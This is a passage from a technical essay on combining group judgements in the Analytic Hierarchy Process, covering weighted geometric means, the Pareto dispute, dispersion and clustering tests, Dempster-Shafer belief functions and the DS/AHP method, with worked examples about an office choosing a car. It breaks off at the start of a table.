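AIJ also lets a person's weight differ from matrix to matrix, whereas merging final totals allows only one weight per person. With AIJ, the mechanic's answers can count for more when the office compares the cars' reliability and for no more than anyone else's when it compares the criteria.

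### The weighted geometric mean

Suppose the office leaves the criteria to the driver and the manager, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The driver judges reliability four times as important as fuel economy, and the manager judges it half as important. The *weighted geometric mean* raises each judgement to the power of its author's weight and multiplies the results:

4^0.75 × (1/2)^0.25 = 2.828 × 0.841 = 2.38

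For *m* members with weights *p*₁ to *p*ₘ that sum to one, the merged entry is

*a*ᵢⱼ(group) = *a*ᵢⱼ(1)^*p*₁ × *a*ᵢⱼ(2)^*p*₂ × … × *a*ᵢⱼ(*m*)^*p*ₘ

Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, explains a weight as the number of times a person's judgement is counted. The driver has three times the manager's weight, so the office could get the same result by entering the driver's 4 three times and the manager's 1/2 once, then taking the fourth root of the product.

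In the opposite cell, the same formula gives (1/4)^0.75 × 2^0.25 = 0.42, which is the reciprocal of 2.38, as a comparison matrix requires. A weighted arithmetic mean gives 3.125 in one cell and 0.6875 in the other, but the reciprocal of 3.125 is 0.32. With equal weights, the arithmetic means would be 2.25 and 1.125, so each criterion would count as more important than the other.

Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only rule for combining judgements that meets four conditions. *Separability* means that each judgement contributes its own term, and the rule combines these terms by one continuous operation. *Unanimity* means that if everyone gives the same judgement, it becomes the group's judgement. *Homogeneity* means that multiplying every judgement by a number multiplies the group's judgement by the same number. *Reciprocity* means that inverting every judgement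 inverts the group's judgement. The first three conditions allow a family of averages that includes the arithmetic mean, and reciprocity excludes all but the geometric mean. Aczél and Alsina later extended the theorem to members with unequal weights, but it does not determine what those weights should be.

Separability excludes the median, which satisfies the other three conditions when the number of judgements is odd. The median ignores how extreme an outlying judgement is. If three people answer 1/2, 1/2 and 99, the median is 1/2, while the geometric mean is 2.91. A group worried about exaggeration could reasonably prefer the median and give up separability.

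Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, offers a different justification, which also counts against the median. If every member's matrix is consistent, the merged matrix should be too. Suppose one person judges three items equal, and another judges the first three times the second, the second three times the third and the first nine times the third. The arithmetic means of their answers are 2, 2 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 × 2 is not 5. The geometric means are √3, √3 and 3, which are consistent. Dijkstra shows that for two experts, only a weighted geometric mean always preserves consistency, provided that the merged value lies between the two judgements and the rule is the same for every entry. Medians can fail to preserve it. For example, if three people give the consistent answers 4, 1, 4; 1, 4, 4; and 1, 1, 1, the medians are 1,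 1 and 4, but 1 × 1 is not 4.

With AIP, reciprocity no longer restricts the choice of mean, and Forman and Peniwati allow either one. The arithmetic mean is more familiar and is equivalent to adding a layer of people to the hierarchy, between the goal and the criteria. The geometric mean treats the priorities as ratios, and the group then rescales the results to sum to one. It also gives a single member something close to a veto. If two equally weighted members give an alternative priorities of 0.6 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.305 and the geometric mean, before rescaling, is 0.077.

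### When the routes disagree

For a single matrix, AIJ and AIP always agree if the group derives priorities from row geometric means and merges them geometrically. AIJ multiplies across people and then along the row, while AIP multiplies along the row and then across people, and the order does not affect the result. Dijkstra proves that, within a broad class of methods that choose priorities to minimise the average discrepancy from the judgements, only the row geometric mean guarantees this agreement.

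The eigenvector does not have it. Bozóki and Csató reproduce a counterexample with two members and five alternatives. The first member judges alternative 1 twice as good as 3, 2 twice as good as 4, and 3 twice as good as 5, and considers every other pair equal. The second member gives the same answers with 3 and 5 exchanged. The eigenvector priorities, in per cent, are as follows, with AIP using equal weights and the geometric mean:

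| Alternative | Member 1 | Member 2 | AIP | AIJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.06 | 23.06 | 23.09 | 22.69 |
| 2 | 22.43 | 22.43 | 22.46 | 23.12 |
| 3 | 20.26 | 17.23 | 18.71 | 18.38 |
| 4 | 17.02 | 17.02 | 17.04 | 17.42 |
| 5 | 17.23 | 20.26 | 18.71 | 18.38 |

Both members rank alternative 1 first, and so does AIP, but AIJ ranks alternative 2 first. Bozóki and Csató call this *group incoherence for choice*. Both members' matrices have a consistency ratio of about 0.05, so inconsistency does not obviously explain the result.

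For each member, alternatives 1 and 2 both win one comparison by a factor of 2, and alternative 1 gets the higher priority because it beats a stronger rival. Merging the matrices replaces alternative 1's single win with two wins by a factor of √2, or 1.41. These factors still multiply to 2, so the row geometric mean ties alternatives 1 and 2 in all three matrices. The eigenvector method, however, uses a weighted sum of each row's entries. Alternative 1's two entries of 1.41 exceed the equal-preference value of 1 by a total of 0.83, while alternative 2's single entry of 2 exceeds it by 1.

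The margins in this example are under one percentage point. The problem cannot occur with three alternatives, because the eigenvector and the row geometric mean then coincide. Bozóki and Csató say that nobody has yet studied how often it happens. Lin, Kou and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregation of the nearest consistency matrices with the acceptable consensus in AHP-GDM*, avoid it by replacing each member's matrix with the nearest consistent one before merging. The two routes then give the same result whichever method is used to calculate the priorities. But the entries of the nearest consistent matrix are the ratios of the row geometric means, so this fix in effect replaces the eigenvector with the row geometric mean.

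### The Pareto dispute

Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone in a group prefers A to B, the group should too. Ramanathan and Ganesh showed in 1994 that AIJ can violate this principle, using an example with five criteria and three alternatives. They recommended AIP with an arithmetic mean in every case. AIP cannot violate the principle, because if every member gives A a higher total than B, any weighted average of A's totals is higher than the same average of B's.

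Forman and Peniwati constructed a simpler violation with two alternatives, three equally important criteria and three people. On the first criterion, two people judge the second alternative twice as good, and the third person judges the first alternative 99 times as good, which gives a geometric mean of 2.91 in favour of the first. The second criterion is similar, with a different person as the outlier. On the third, everyone judges the second alternative nine times as good. If the numbers on the second criterion match those on the first, the members give the second alternative totals of 0.74, 0.53 and 0.53, so all three prefer it. The merged matrices give it only 0.47, so the first alternative wins. This result comes from merging the judgements on each criterion before adding up the criteria, not from the eigenvector, because a two-item matrix is always consistent.

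They reply to Ramanathan and Ganesh that the Pareto principle is irrelevant to a group that acts as a unit. Such a group never calculates individual totals, so there are no individual preferences for the result to contradict. If the members act as individuals, the group should use AIP, which doesn't violate the principle.

The number 99 is far outside Saaty's scale, but judgements within the scale can cause the same trouble if members also weight the criteria differently. Suppose the manager and the driver have equal weight and are choosing between two cars, X and Y. The manager considers fuel economy nine times as important as reliability, and judges Y twice as good on fuel economy and X nine times as good on reliability. The driver considers reliability nine times as important as fuel economy, and judges Y twice as good on reliability and X nine times as good on fuel economy. Each of them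 gives Y a total of 0.61 and X 0.39. In the merged matrices, the criteria are equally important and X is 2.12 times as good on both, so X wins by 0.68 to 0.32.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judgements are about. Fuel economy and reliability are largely matters of fact, and each person prefers Y because of an estimate that the other strongly disputes. Two people pooling their knowledge for the firm could sensibly conclude that X is better, or at least look up the fuel figures. If the judgements expressed tastes, the office would buy a car that neither person wants. "Irrelevant" is therefore too strong. Even a group that acts as a unit can easily calculate its members' separate totals, and if the merged result contradicts a unanimous preference, the members should find out why before they act on it.

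Other defenders of AIJ answered differently. In *Dispersion Of Group Judgments*, Saaty and Vargas say that Ramanathan and Ganesh were wrong to conclude that the geometric mean violates the principle. The geometric mean satisfies it on a single comparison, since a geometric mean of numbers above 1 is above 1. But Saaty and Vargas grant that satisfying the principle on every comparison does not guarantee satisfying it for the priorities. Scala and colleagues also cite van den Honert and Lootsma, who argued in 1996 that merging judgements satisfies the principle in AHP with the multiplicative synthesis rule. Their argument holds if all members share the same criterion weights, because the whole calculation is then a single product. It can fail when members' criterion weights differ. In the example of X and Y, the multiplicative rule also chooses X, although both members prefer Y.

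Saaty makes the broader claim that AHP escapes Arrow's theorem because group members supply ratios and not just rankings. The theorem proves that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions, which include the Pareto principle and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ratios do contain more information than rankings, but using them assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's. The independence of irrelevant alternatives also remains a problem wherever a member's own ranking is open to rank reversal.

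### When an average hides a split group

If one person answers 9 and another 1/9, the geometric mean is 1. Meixner, Haas and Pöchtrager (2016), in *AHP Group Decision Making and Clustering*, point out that this represents neither opinion. The consistency ratio does not detect such disagreement. von Solms (2009), in *Homogeneity and Choice Aggregation in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes two judges with exactly opposite views on three criteria. Their individual matrices are both perfectly consistent, and so is the merged matrix.

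Saaty and Vargas propose a test for each comparison. They divide every judgement by the group's geometric mean, invert any ratio below 1, and take the geometric mean of the results. This *geometric dispersion* is 1 if everyone agrees. For judgements of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 it is 1.40, so members typically differ from the group's figure by a factor of 1.4. They then calculate the probability that a group of the same size would show so little dispersion if it answered at random. If this is below 5 per cent, the geometric mean can represent the group. The judgements above pass, with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Judgements of 1/2, 2, 1, 1/3 and 4 have a dispersion of 2.19 and a probability of 16 per cent, so they fail, and the members should discuss that comparison again.

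Both sets of answers come from an example in which five people compare four items. Three of the six comparisons fail the test. The members' priorities for the first item range from 0.27 to 0.58, and two members rank another item first. Saaty and Vargas then replace the most scattered judgements with closer ones. After this change, the priorities range from 0.40 to 0.54, and all five members rank the first item first.

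Passing the test shows only that a group agrees more than random answers would, which is a low standard. Suppose five of ten people judge A twice as good as B, and the other five judge B twice as good as A. Their dispersion is 2, which passes comfortably by the published figures, although the group is evenly divided and no member holds its average judgement of 1. The published figures also appear too lenient. Under the test's own assumption about random answers, the dispersion of a large group tends to 3, but the distribution that Saaty and Vargas fitted for 50 people has a mean of about 3.75. An analyst can avoid this problem by simulating random groups directly.

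Another measure, Saaty's *compatibility index*, compares whole matrices. It divides each entry in one matrix by the corresponding entry in another and averages the results, so identical matrices score 1. The usual limit is 1.10. Von Solms compared the matrices of 18 managers, who had judged five environmental risks, with the group's merged matrix. Seventeen exceeded the limit, and the average index was 1.61. From another set of managers, von Solms picked the ten with the most consistent answers, and all ten exceeded the limit. The managers in each set had similar backgrounds, and even they rarely met the limit, so a group that applied it strictly could hardly ever average its judgements.

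With many members, it may be more useful to find out who disagrees with whom. Meixner and colleagues took 20 people's priorities for five attributes and calculated the squared distance between every two people. They merged the two closest into a cluster, using the geometric mean of their matrices, derived its priorities, and repeated the process until everyone was in one cluster. The total distance within clusters rose sharply when four clusters became three, so they examined the four:

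| Cluster | Members | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Attribute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.107 | 0.255 | 0.329 | 0.104 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.233 | 0.367 | 0.255 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.275 | 0.159 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.029 | 0.378 |
| Everyone | 20 | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.340 | 0.088 | 0.181 |

The overall result describes the largest cluster well but the others poorly. Cluster 2 puts attribute 2 first, and the single person in cluster 4 gives attribute 5 twice its overall priority. The merged matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.002, lower than any of the 20 members' own ratios, because individual inconsistencies cancel out in the average. Meixner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing where to stop merging is a judgement call. An organiser can use the clusters to decide which members to bring together,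 but the clusters do not explain why members disagree.

A group that discovers a split can return to discussion, but Von Solms lists the risks of groupthink, pressure to conform, domination by powerful members, and polarisation, in which the group's original leaning becomes more extreme. Anonymous rounds, in which members see only the group's average before they revise their answers, reduce some of these pressures. *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making* (Brunelli, 2019) shows that small groups cannot rely on this anonymity. A driver who answered 4 with a weight of 0.75 and sees a group figure of 2.38 can work out that the manager answered 1/2. In Brunelli's example of four equally weighted people, one who answered 7 and sees an average of 7.42 can deduce that each of the others answered at least 6. In simulations, such inferences became much weaker with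 more than seven members.

Discussion may also fail, as it did with the nuclear company's experts, whose disagreement led Scala and colleagues to calculate weights from the answers. Lin and colleagues go further. They find the comparison with the largest ratio between the highest and lowest answers, and replace the most discordant answer with the geometric mean of the others. This raises the measured consensus by deleting the dissent. Little is lost if the outlier was a typing error, but a well-informed dissenter loses any say on that comparison. When members will not change their answers, reporting the result for each cluster is more honest, though somebody still has to choose between the clusters.

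### A member who does not know

Lin and colleagues note that both routes require complete and accurate judgements. The driver, who has driven only cars A and C, cannot supply them for all four cars. If the driver enters 1 for every unfamiliar pair, this counts as a firm opinion that the cars are equal. Suppose that the mechanic, with a weight of 0.75, judges one car four times as reliable as another, and the driver, with a weight of 0.25, enters 1 out of ignorance. The driver's lack of knowledge then reduces the merged judgement from 4 to 4^0.75, or about 2.83.

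The office could instead omit the driver's answer and give the mechanic the full weight for that pair, which leaves the judgement at 4. But the office would record the same 4 if both members had examined the cars and agreed. Changing the weights for only some pairs in a matrix can also make the merged matrix inconsistent, even when each member's answers are consistent.

Kułakowski and Szybowski see an advantage for AIP here, because methods exist for deriving a member's priorities from an incomplete matrix. But the driver's single comparison of A and C links neither car to B or D, so it can't determine priorities for all four. Even if the driver could add two more comparisons, the resulting priorities would enter the average with the driver's full weight, as if the driver had made all six comparisons.

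A merged entry of 1 can therefore mean that everyone considers two cars equal, that the office is evenly split, or that nobody knows anything about them. The members' original answers show whether they were split, but if members enter 1 when they don't know, those answers look the same as considered judgements of equality.

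## Recording ignorance with belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, gives a decision maker separate ways to record ignorance about two cars and a considered judgement that they are equal. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s for statistical inference, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes the basic idea as distributing belief over a list of possible answers, with some portions going to single answers and others only to sets of answers.

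### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose car D is no longer for sale, and the office wants to know which of A, B and C will break down least. The theory requires a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true, so the example ignores ties. The list here is Θ = {A, B, C}, which has eight subsets: the empty set, the three single cars, the three pairs and Θ itself.

Each person has one unit of belief to divide among these subsets, and the empty set gets none of it. A subset's share is its *mass*, written *m*. The mechanic has some evidence for A in particular, and more evidence that the answer is either A or B:

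*m*({A}) = 0.3, *m*({A, B}) = 0.5, *m*(Θ) = 0.2

The 0.5 is the mechanic's support for A and B as a pair, which the mechanic cannot divide between the two cars. The 0.2 on Θ is *ignorance* because it supports only what everyone already knows, that one of the three cars is the answer.

Shafer's account illustrates what such numbers mean with a seventeenth-century example from Bishop George Hooper, who considered witnesses with a known probability of being reliable. If a witness is reliable with probability 0.6 and names A, the testimony puts a mass of 0.6 on A. The other 0.4 goes to Θ rather than {B, C}, because an unreliable witness's testimony is no evidence for or against A.

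The *belief* in a set is the total mass of the subsets it contains, which is the mass that must support it. The *plausibility* of a set is the total mass of the subsets that overlap it, which is the mass that could support it. The mechanic's belief in A is 0.3, but A's plausibility is 1, because A belongs to every subset to which the mechanic gave mass. The plausibility of a set is one minus the belief in its complement. For example, the mechanic's belief in {A, B} is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the plausibility of C is 0.2.

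The *pignistic probability*, named after the Latin word for a wager, turns masses into ordinary probabilities by sharing each mass equally among the members of its set. Car A gets 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.617. The mechanic's complete figures are:

| Car | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.617 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.317 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

### Why equal probabilities are different

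Two people can both rule out C but know different amounts about A and B. One has studied long repair records and concluded that A and B are equally likely to be the most reliable. This person assigns a mass of 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B, so each car has a belief and a plausibility of 0.5. The other knows only that C is bad and assigns a mass of 1 to {A, B}, so A and B each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 in both cases, so the two people would bet alike if they had to bet at once, and only the masses show which of them has studied A and B.

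Equal probabilities also depend on how one describes the problem. Dezert (2017), in *Information Fusion with Belief Functions and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, considers a quantity known only to lie between 1 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over this range gives a one-in-two chance that the quantity is above the midpoint, 1.5. Its reciprocal is known only to lie between 0.5 and 1, yet the same distribution gives only a one-in-three chance that the reciprocal is above its midpoint, 0.75. Someone ignorant about fuel consumption would therefore hold different opinions depending on whether it is measured in litres per kilometre or kilometres per litre. Putting all the mass on Θ avoids this inconsistency.

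### Dempster's rule

The driver has driven A and C without trouble, found C slightly better and knows nothing about B. The driver's masses are 0.3 on {C}, 0.3 on {A, C} and 0.4 on Θ. To combine them with the mechanic's, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass of one person by every mass of the other and assigns each product to the *intersection* of the two sets, meaning the cars they have in common:

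| Mechanic | Driver: {C} 0.3 | Driver: {A, C} 0.3 | Driver: Θ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{A} 0.3** | empty 0.09 | {A} 0.09 | {A} 0.12 |
| **{A, B} 0.5** | empty 0.15 | {A} 0.15 | {A, B} 0.20 |
| **Θ 0.2** | {C} 0.06 | {A, C} 0.06 | Θ 0.08 |

The two products on the empty set come from sets with no car in common. Their total, *K* = 0.24, is the *conflict*. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − *K*, or 0.76, so that the masses sum to one again. For any non-empty set *S*,

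*m*(*S*) = (sum of *m*₁(*X*)*m*₂(*Y*) over all *X* and *Y* whose intersection is *S*) / (1 − *K*)

The three products on {A} add up to 0.36, so its combined mass is 0.36/0.76 = 0.474. The other masses are 0.263 for {A, B}, 0.079 for {C}, 0.079 for {A, C} and 0.105 for Θ. Much of the mass on {A} comes from combining the mechanic's {A, B} with the driver's {A, C}, which have only A in common, although neither opinion singles it out.

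A person who assigns all their mass to Θ does not change the other person's masses when the two are combined, whereas in ordinary AHP a 1 entered out of ignorance weakens the other person's judgement.

The rule also gives different results for the two people who ruled out C. Suppose a test report puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on Θ. Combining this with the mass of 1 on {A, B} gives 0.6 to A and leaves 0.4 on the pair. Combining it with 0.5 on each car gives 0.714 to A and 0.286 to B, with no mass left on any pair. Someone who entered equal probabilities out of ignorance would therefore leave no record of that ignorance.

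Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* describes the justification Shafer gave in 1981 for discarding the conflict. In Shafer's example, each source picks a code at random, with known chances, and uses it to encode a true message. The receiver doesn't know which code the source picked, so decodes the message with each possible code and gives each resulting meaning the chance of its code. With two sources, some pairs of codes produce contradictory meanings. Since both messages are true, the sources cannot have used those pairs, so the receiver removes them and rescales the remaining chances. The argument is sound for coded messages, but it relies on both messages being true and on the sources having picked their codes independently. Wilson adds that it is often very hard to say whether real evidence resembles such codes.

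### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a tumour. The conflict is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999. The only product from matching diagnoses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a tumour. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule treats a tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

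Zadeh and Ralescu concluded in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1986) that some evidence cannot be combined. They treat masses as proportions of a population in which each individual has two entries, one from each source, and they require the two entries to be compatible for every individual. If 99 of 100 patients had meningitis and 99 had concussion, at least 98 would have both, but in the example no patient can have both. This requirement is so strict that it excludes any two people who give different probabilities to single alternatives. It also excludes the mechanic and the driver, because the driver's 0.3 on C is compatible only with the mechanic's mass on Θ, which is just 0.2. Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different population model in which Dempster's rule still applies.

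Defenders of the rule accept the arithmetic but say the inputs are at fault. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, points out that a doctor who puts no mass on any set containing concussion has declared concussion impossible. The other doctor has likewise declared meningitis impossible. If both are fully reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left, however small its mass. Real doctors are unlikely to mean this, and a small allowance for error changes the result. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured disease to Θ, the rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion, 0.015 to a tumour and 0.005 to Θ.

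The usual advice is therefore to discount the sources first, moving part of each one's mass to Θ according to its reliability. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues against using discounting as an ad hoc repair after a strange result, and adds that no theory establishes in advance when the rule can be trusted. The first objection is right, but it does not apply to a discount that the analyst sets beforehand for every source. When the sources are people, some allowance for error is always justified. A harder problem is that the result can depend heavily on the size of the discount, as the single percentage point shows.

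Checking for high conflict is not enough protection. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* (Dezert, Tchamova and Han) gives a case in which one source has no effect at any level of conflict. Applied to the cars, one person puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, and another puts 0.7 on C, 0.2 on {A, B} and 0.1 on Θ. The rule returns the first person's masses unchanged, and would still do so if the second person moved 0.6 from C to {A, B}. *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) replies that the first person has excluded C and the second has no opinion on A against B, so the second has nothing to add. This explains the result but does not make it good advice for a committee. If the first person moves 0.1 from A to Θ, C's combined mass rises from 0 to 0.19.

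Dezert, Tchamova and Han also reproduced Zadeh's example in an electronic circuit, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Two branches sent currents in these proportions through three lamps. With both branches on, the lamps' shares of the current were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is the average of the two sources and very different from Dempster's result. Dezert and his colleagues conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents in such a circuit add up, so the result was bound to be close to an average, and the experiment does not show how to combine two doctors' opinions about one disease.

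Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. Yager's rule moves it to Θ, which in Zadeh's example leaves 0.9999 on ignorance and 0.0001 on the tumour. Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that disagree, so 0.9801 goes to "meningitis or concussion". PCR5, which DSmT-AHP uses, returns the conflict to the sets that produced it. For a patient, "meningitis or concussion" is the most useful of these answers, because it identifies the two conditions that the next test should distinguish.

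### When sources are independent

Dempster's rule multiplies masses as one multiplies the probabilities of independent events. Shafer requires the sources to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", a condition on where opinions come from, not on whether they agree. Daniel imagines two military experts watching an aircraft from the same hotel terrace. Their opinions are highly dependent because they have the same view and similar training. An expert on the terrace and another at a distant radar station are much closer to independent. In Daniel's other example, a forecast, a postcard and a photograph may all indicate that it was sunny in Brest on 1 April 1910, and their agreement doesn't make them dependent.

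Colleagues who share information don't meet the condition, and this can change which option wins. Suppose two people in the office have read the same magazine review, and each puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on Θ. A third has tested the cars and puts 0.6 on B and 0.4 on Θ. Dempster's rule treats the shared review as two pieces of evidence, which raises the readers' combined mass on A to 0.75. After the third person's evidence is added, the final masses are 0.55 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.18 for Θ. If the office counts the review only once, B leads A by 0.43 to 0.29.

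Criteria raise the same problem in DS/AHP, which treats each one as a separate source of evidence about the best alternative. Fuel economy and running costs both include the fuel bill, so a car that uses little fuel gets credit for it twice. Even criteria that don't overlap may share a source if one person judges them all. A driver who simply likes car C may favour it on comfort, handling and reliability alike.

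Few committees will meet the condition exactly, since their members usually talk to one another. Shafer's advice to break evidence into simple components suggests a partial remedy. The office can enter the magazine review once, as its own source, and ask each reader only for what they know besides. If the shared part cannot be isolated, Daniel recommends an averaging rule for highly dependent sources, because averaging two identical opinions leaves them unchanged. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (Cattaneo, 2003) generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the products in the table with other joint masses. For the two readers, one could put 0.5 on "both support A" and 0.5 on "neither tells us anything", which gives A a mass of 0.5, as it should. Somebody still has to judge how much the sources overlap, because this cannot be worked out from the opinions alone.

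### Choosing from the intervals

Shafer's book dealt with judging evidence and left decisions to others, so the theory has no single rule for choosing an alternative. The combined masses of the mechanic and the driver give:

| Car | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.474 | 0.921 | 0.680 |
| B | 0 | 0.368 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.079 | 0.263 | 0.154 |

Car A ranks first by every measure. Its belief exceeds the plausibility of each rival, so it would stay first however the masses on pairs and on Θ were divided. An analyst should check for this before choosing a measure, because it makes the choice unnecessary.

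Second place depends on whether the cars are ranked by belief or by plausibility. C has the higher belief because the driver singled it out and nobody singled out B, but B has the higher plausibility because less of the evidence counts against it. A buyer who wants positive evidence before spending money has reason to use belief, though this penalises cars that people could judge only as part of a pair. Plausibility is better for drawing up a shortlist, where the aim is to avoid dropping a good car too early. Using it to choose the final purchase can favour obscure cars, since a car nobody knows anything about can have a plausibility of 1.

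Pignistic probability lies between belief and plausibility and always gives a complete set of probabilities, which is convenient when the office has to choose now. But it brings back the equal division that the masses were meant to avoid. If B comes in two versions and the office lists them separately, with no new evidence about either, the calculation splits the mass on {A, B} among three cars and the mass on Θ among four. A's pignistic probability falls from 0.680 to 0.627, while its belief and plausibility stay the same. Each version of B drops below C, with 0.114 against C's 0.145.

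The interval between belief and plausibility shows how much of the combined mass remains undecided, but even a narrow interval may not contain the true probability. In what Dezert, Tchamova and Han call the classical interpretation, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest values that the true probability could have. Shafer regards a theory of such bounds as a different theory, and an example from Xu and colleagues shows why. One source puts 0.8 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.1 on the pair, and another puts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the same sets. Dempster's rule gives A a belief of 0.897 and a plausibility of 0.923. If each source had first assigned its undecided mass to A, the combined figure would have been 0.973, which is higher than the plausibility.

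## DS/AHP for one decision maker

The examples so far have assumed that the mechanic and the driver could state their masses, but few people can say offhand that their evidence gives 0.3 to car A and 0.5 to the pair A and B. DS/AHP derives these figures from judgements similar to those in ordinary AHP. It keeps the hierarchy of goal, criteria and alternatives, and the decision maker still weights the criteria by comparing them in pairs, so only the treatment of the alternatives changes.

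### Judging subsets against the whole set

On each criterion, the person picks out one or more subsets of alternatives and states how strongly they prefer each one to the full set Θ. Ennaceur (2015), in *New AHP Methods for Handling Uncertainty Within the Belief Function Theory*, gives the labels of the usual scale:

| Opinion of the subset | Scale value |
|---|---|
| moderately favourable | 2 |
| moderately to strongly favourable | 3 |
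| strongly favourable | 4 |
| strongly to extremely favourable | 5 |
| extremely favourable | 6 |

The decision maker does not have to compare the chosen subsets with each other. The subsets on a criterion cannot overlap, but they can leave out some alternatives. A decision maker with no opinion on a criterion chooses no subsets, and all the mass for that criterion stays on Θ, where it has no effect on the other criteria.

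Beynon (2014), in *Reflections on DS/AHP*, works through a problem with eight alternatives, A to H, and three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Subsets and their scale values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | {D} 6, {A, G} 4, {B, C, F} 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | {C, F} 3, {E, H} 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | {C, G} 5, {E, F} 2 |

### From judgements to masses

The judgements on a criterion go into a matrix with one row for each chosen subset and a last row for Θ. The criterion's weight, *p*, multiplies each scale value. For criterion 2, the matrix is:

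| | {C, F} | {E, H} | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{C, F}** | 1 | 0 | 3*p* |
| **{E, H}** | 0 | 1 | 6*p* |
| **Θ** | 1/(3*p*) | 1/(6*p*) | 1 |

The zeros stand for the comparison the person did not make. As in ordinary AHP, the priorities come from the principal eigenvector, but here they serve as masses. Beynon (2002), in *DS/AHP method*, solved the eigenvector problem for any number of subsets, so users don't have to compute an eigenvector.

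Suppose there are *d* subsets with scale values *a*₁ to *a*_d. Let *x*ᵢ be the eigenvector's entry for subset *i*, and *y* its entry for Θ. The row for subset *i* contains only two entries that are not zero, so the condition *Aw* = *λw* becomes

*x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*p* *y* = *λx*ᵢ, which gives *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*p* *y*/(*λ* − 1).

The bottom row requires

*x*₁/(*a*₁*p*) + … + *x*_d/(*a*_d*p*) + *y* = *λy*.

Each of the *d* fractions equals *y*/(*λ* − 1), whatever the scale value. Their sum is therefore *dy*/(*λ* − 1), and it must equal (*λ* − 1)*y*. So (*λ* − 1)² = *d*, and the largest eigenvalue is *λ* = 1 + √*d*. Putting this back into the first equation shows that *x*ᵢ and *y* are in the ratio *a*ᵢ*p* to √*d*. Rescaled to sum to one, they are:

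mass of subset *i* = *a*ᵢ*p* / (*p*Σ*a* + √*d*)

mass of Θ = √*d* / (*p*Σ*a* + √*d*)

where Σ*a* is the sum of the scale values on that criterion. For criterion 2, the three numerators are 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and √2 = 1.414, which add up to 4.114. The masses are 0.219 for {C, F}, 0.438 for {E, H} and 0.343 for Θ.

The masses of two subsets are always in the same ratio as their scale values, here 1 to 2. The criterion's weight determines only how much mass goes to the subsets and how much to Θ. With a weight of 1, the ignorance on criterion 2 would be 0.136, and it approaches 1 as the weight approaches zero. An unimportant criterion therefore has little influence, because most of its mass goes to Θ.

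This makes the criteria's influence less unequal than their weights. The subsets on criterion 1 keep 49 per cent of the mass they would have had at full weight, those on criterion 2 keep 76 per cent, and those on criterion 3 keep 90 per cent. Although criterion 3 has six times the weight of criterion 1, its subsets keep less than twice the share. The weighted sum of ordinary AHP would preserve the ratio of six.

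Dividing a criterion also changes the result. Suppose the analyst splits criterion 2 into two halves, each with a weight of 0.15, and the person gives the same answers on both. Combining the halves by Dempster's rule gives {E, H} a mass of 0.491 and leaves 0.293 on Θ, compared with 0.438 and 0.343 before the split. In a weighted sum, the split would not change the result.

### Combining the three criteria

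For criterion 1, the formula gives {D} a mass of 0.198, {A, G} 0.132, {B, C, F} 0.099 and Θ 0.571. For criterion 3, it gives {C, G} 0.534, {E, F} 0.214 and Θ 0.252. DS/AHP then combines the masses from all three criteria by Dempster's rule. In this example, 45 per cent of the product mass falls on the empty set, and the rule discards it.

After rescaling, the largest masses are 0.192 on {C, G}, 0.177 on {C}, 0.115 on {E, H} and 0.098 on {E}. Ignorance has fallen to 0.091, and the rest is spread over seven other subsets. The decision maker never picked out C by itself, so its mass of 0.177 comes from overlaps, mostly between {C, F} on criterion 2 and {C, G} on criterion 3.

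Beynon then looks for the best subset of each size:

| | One alternative | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
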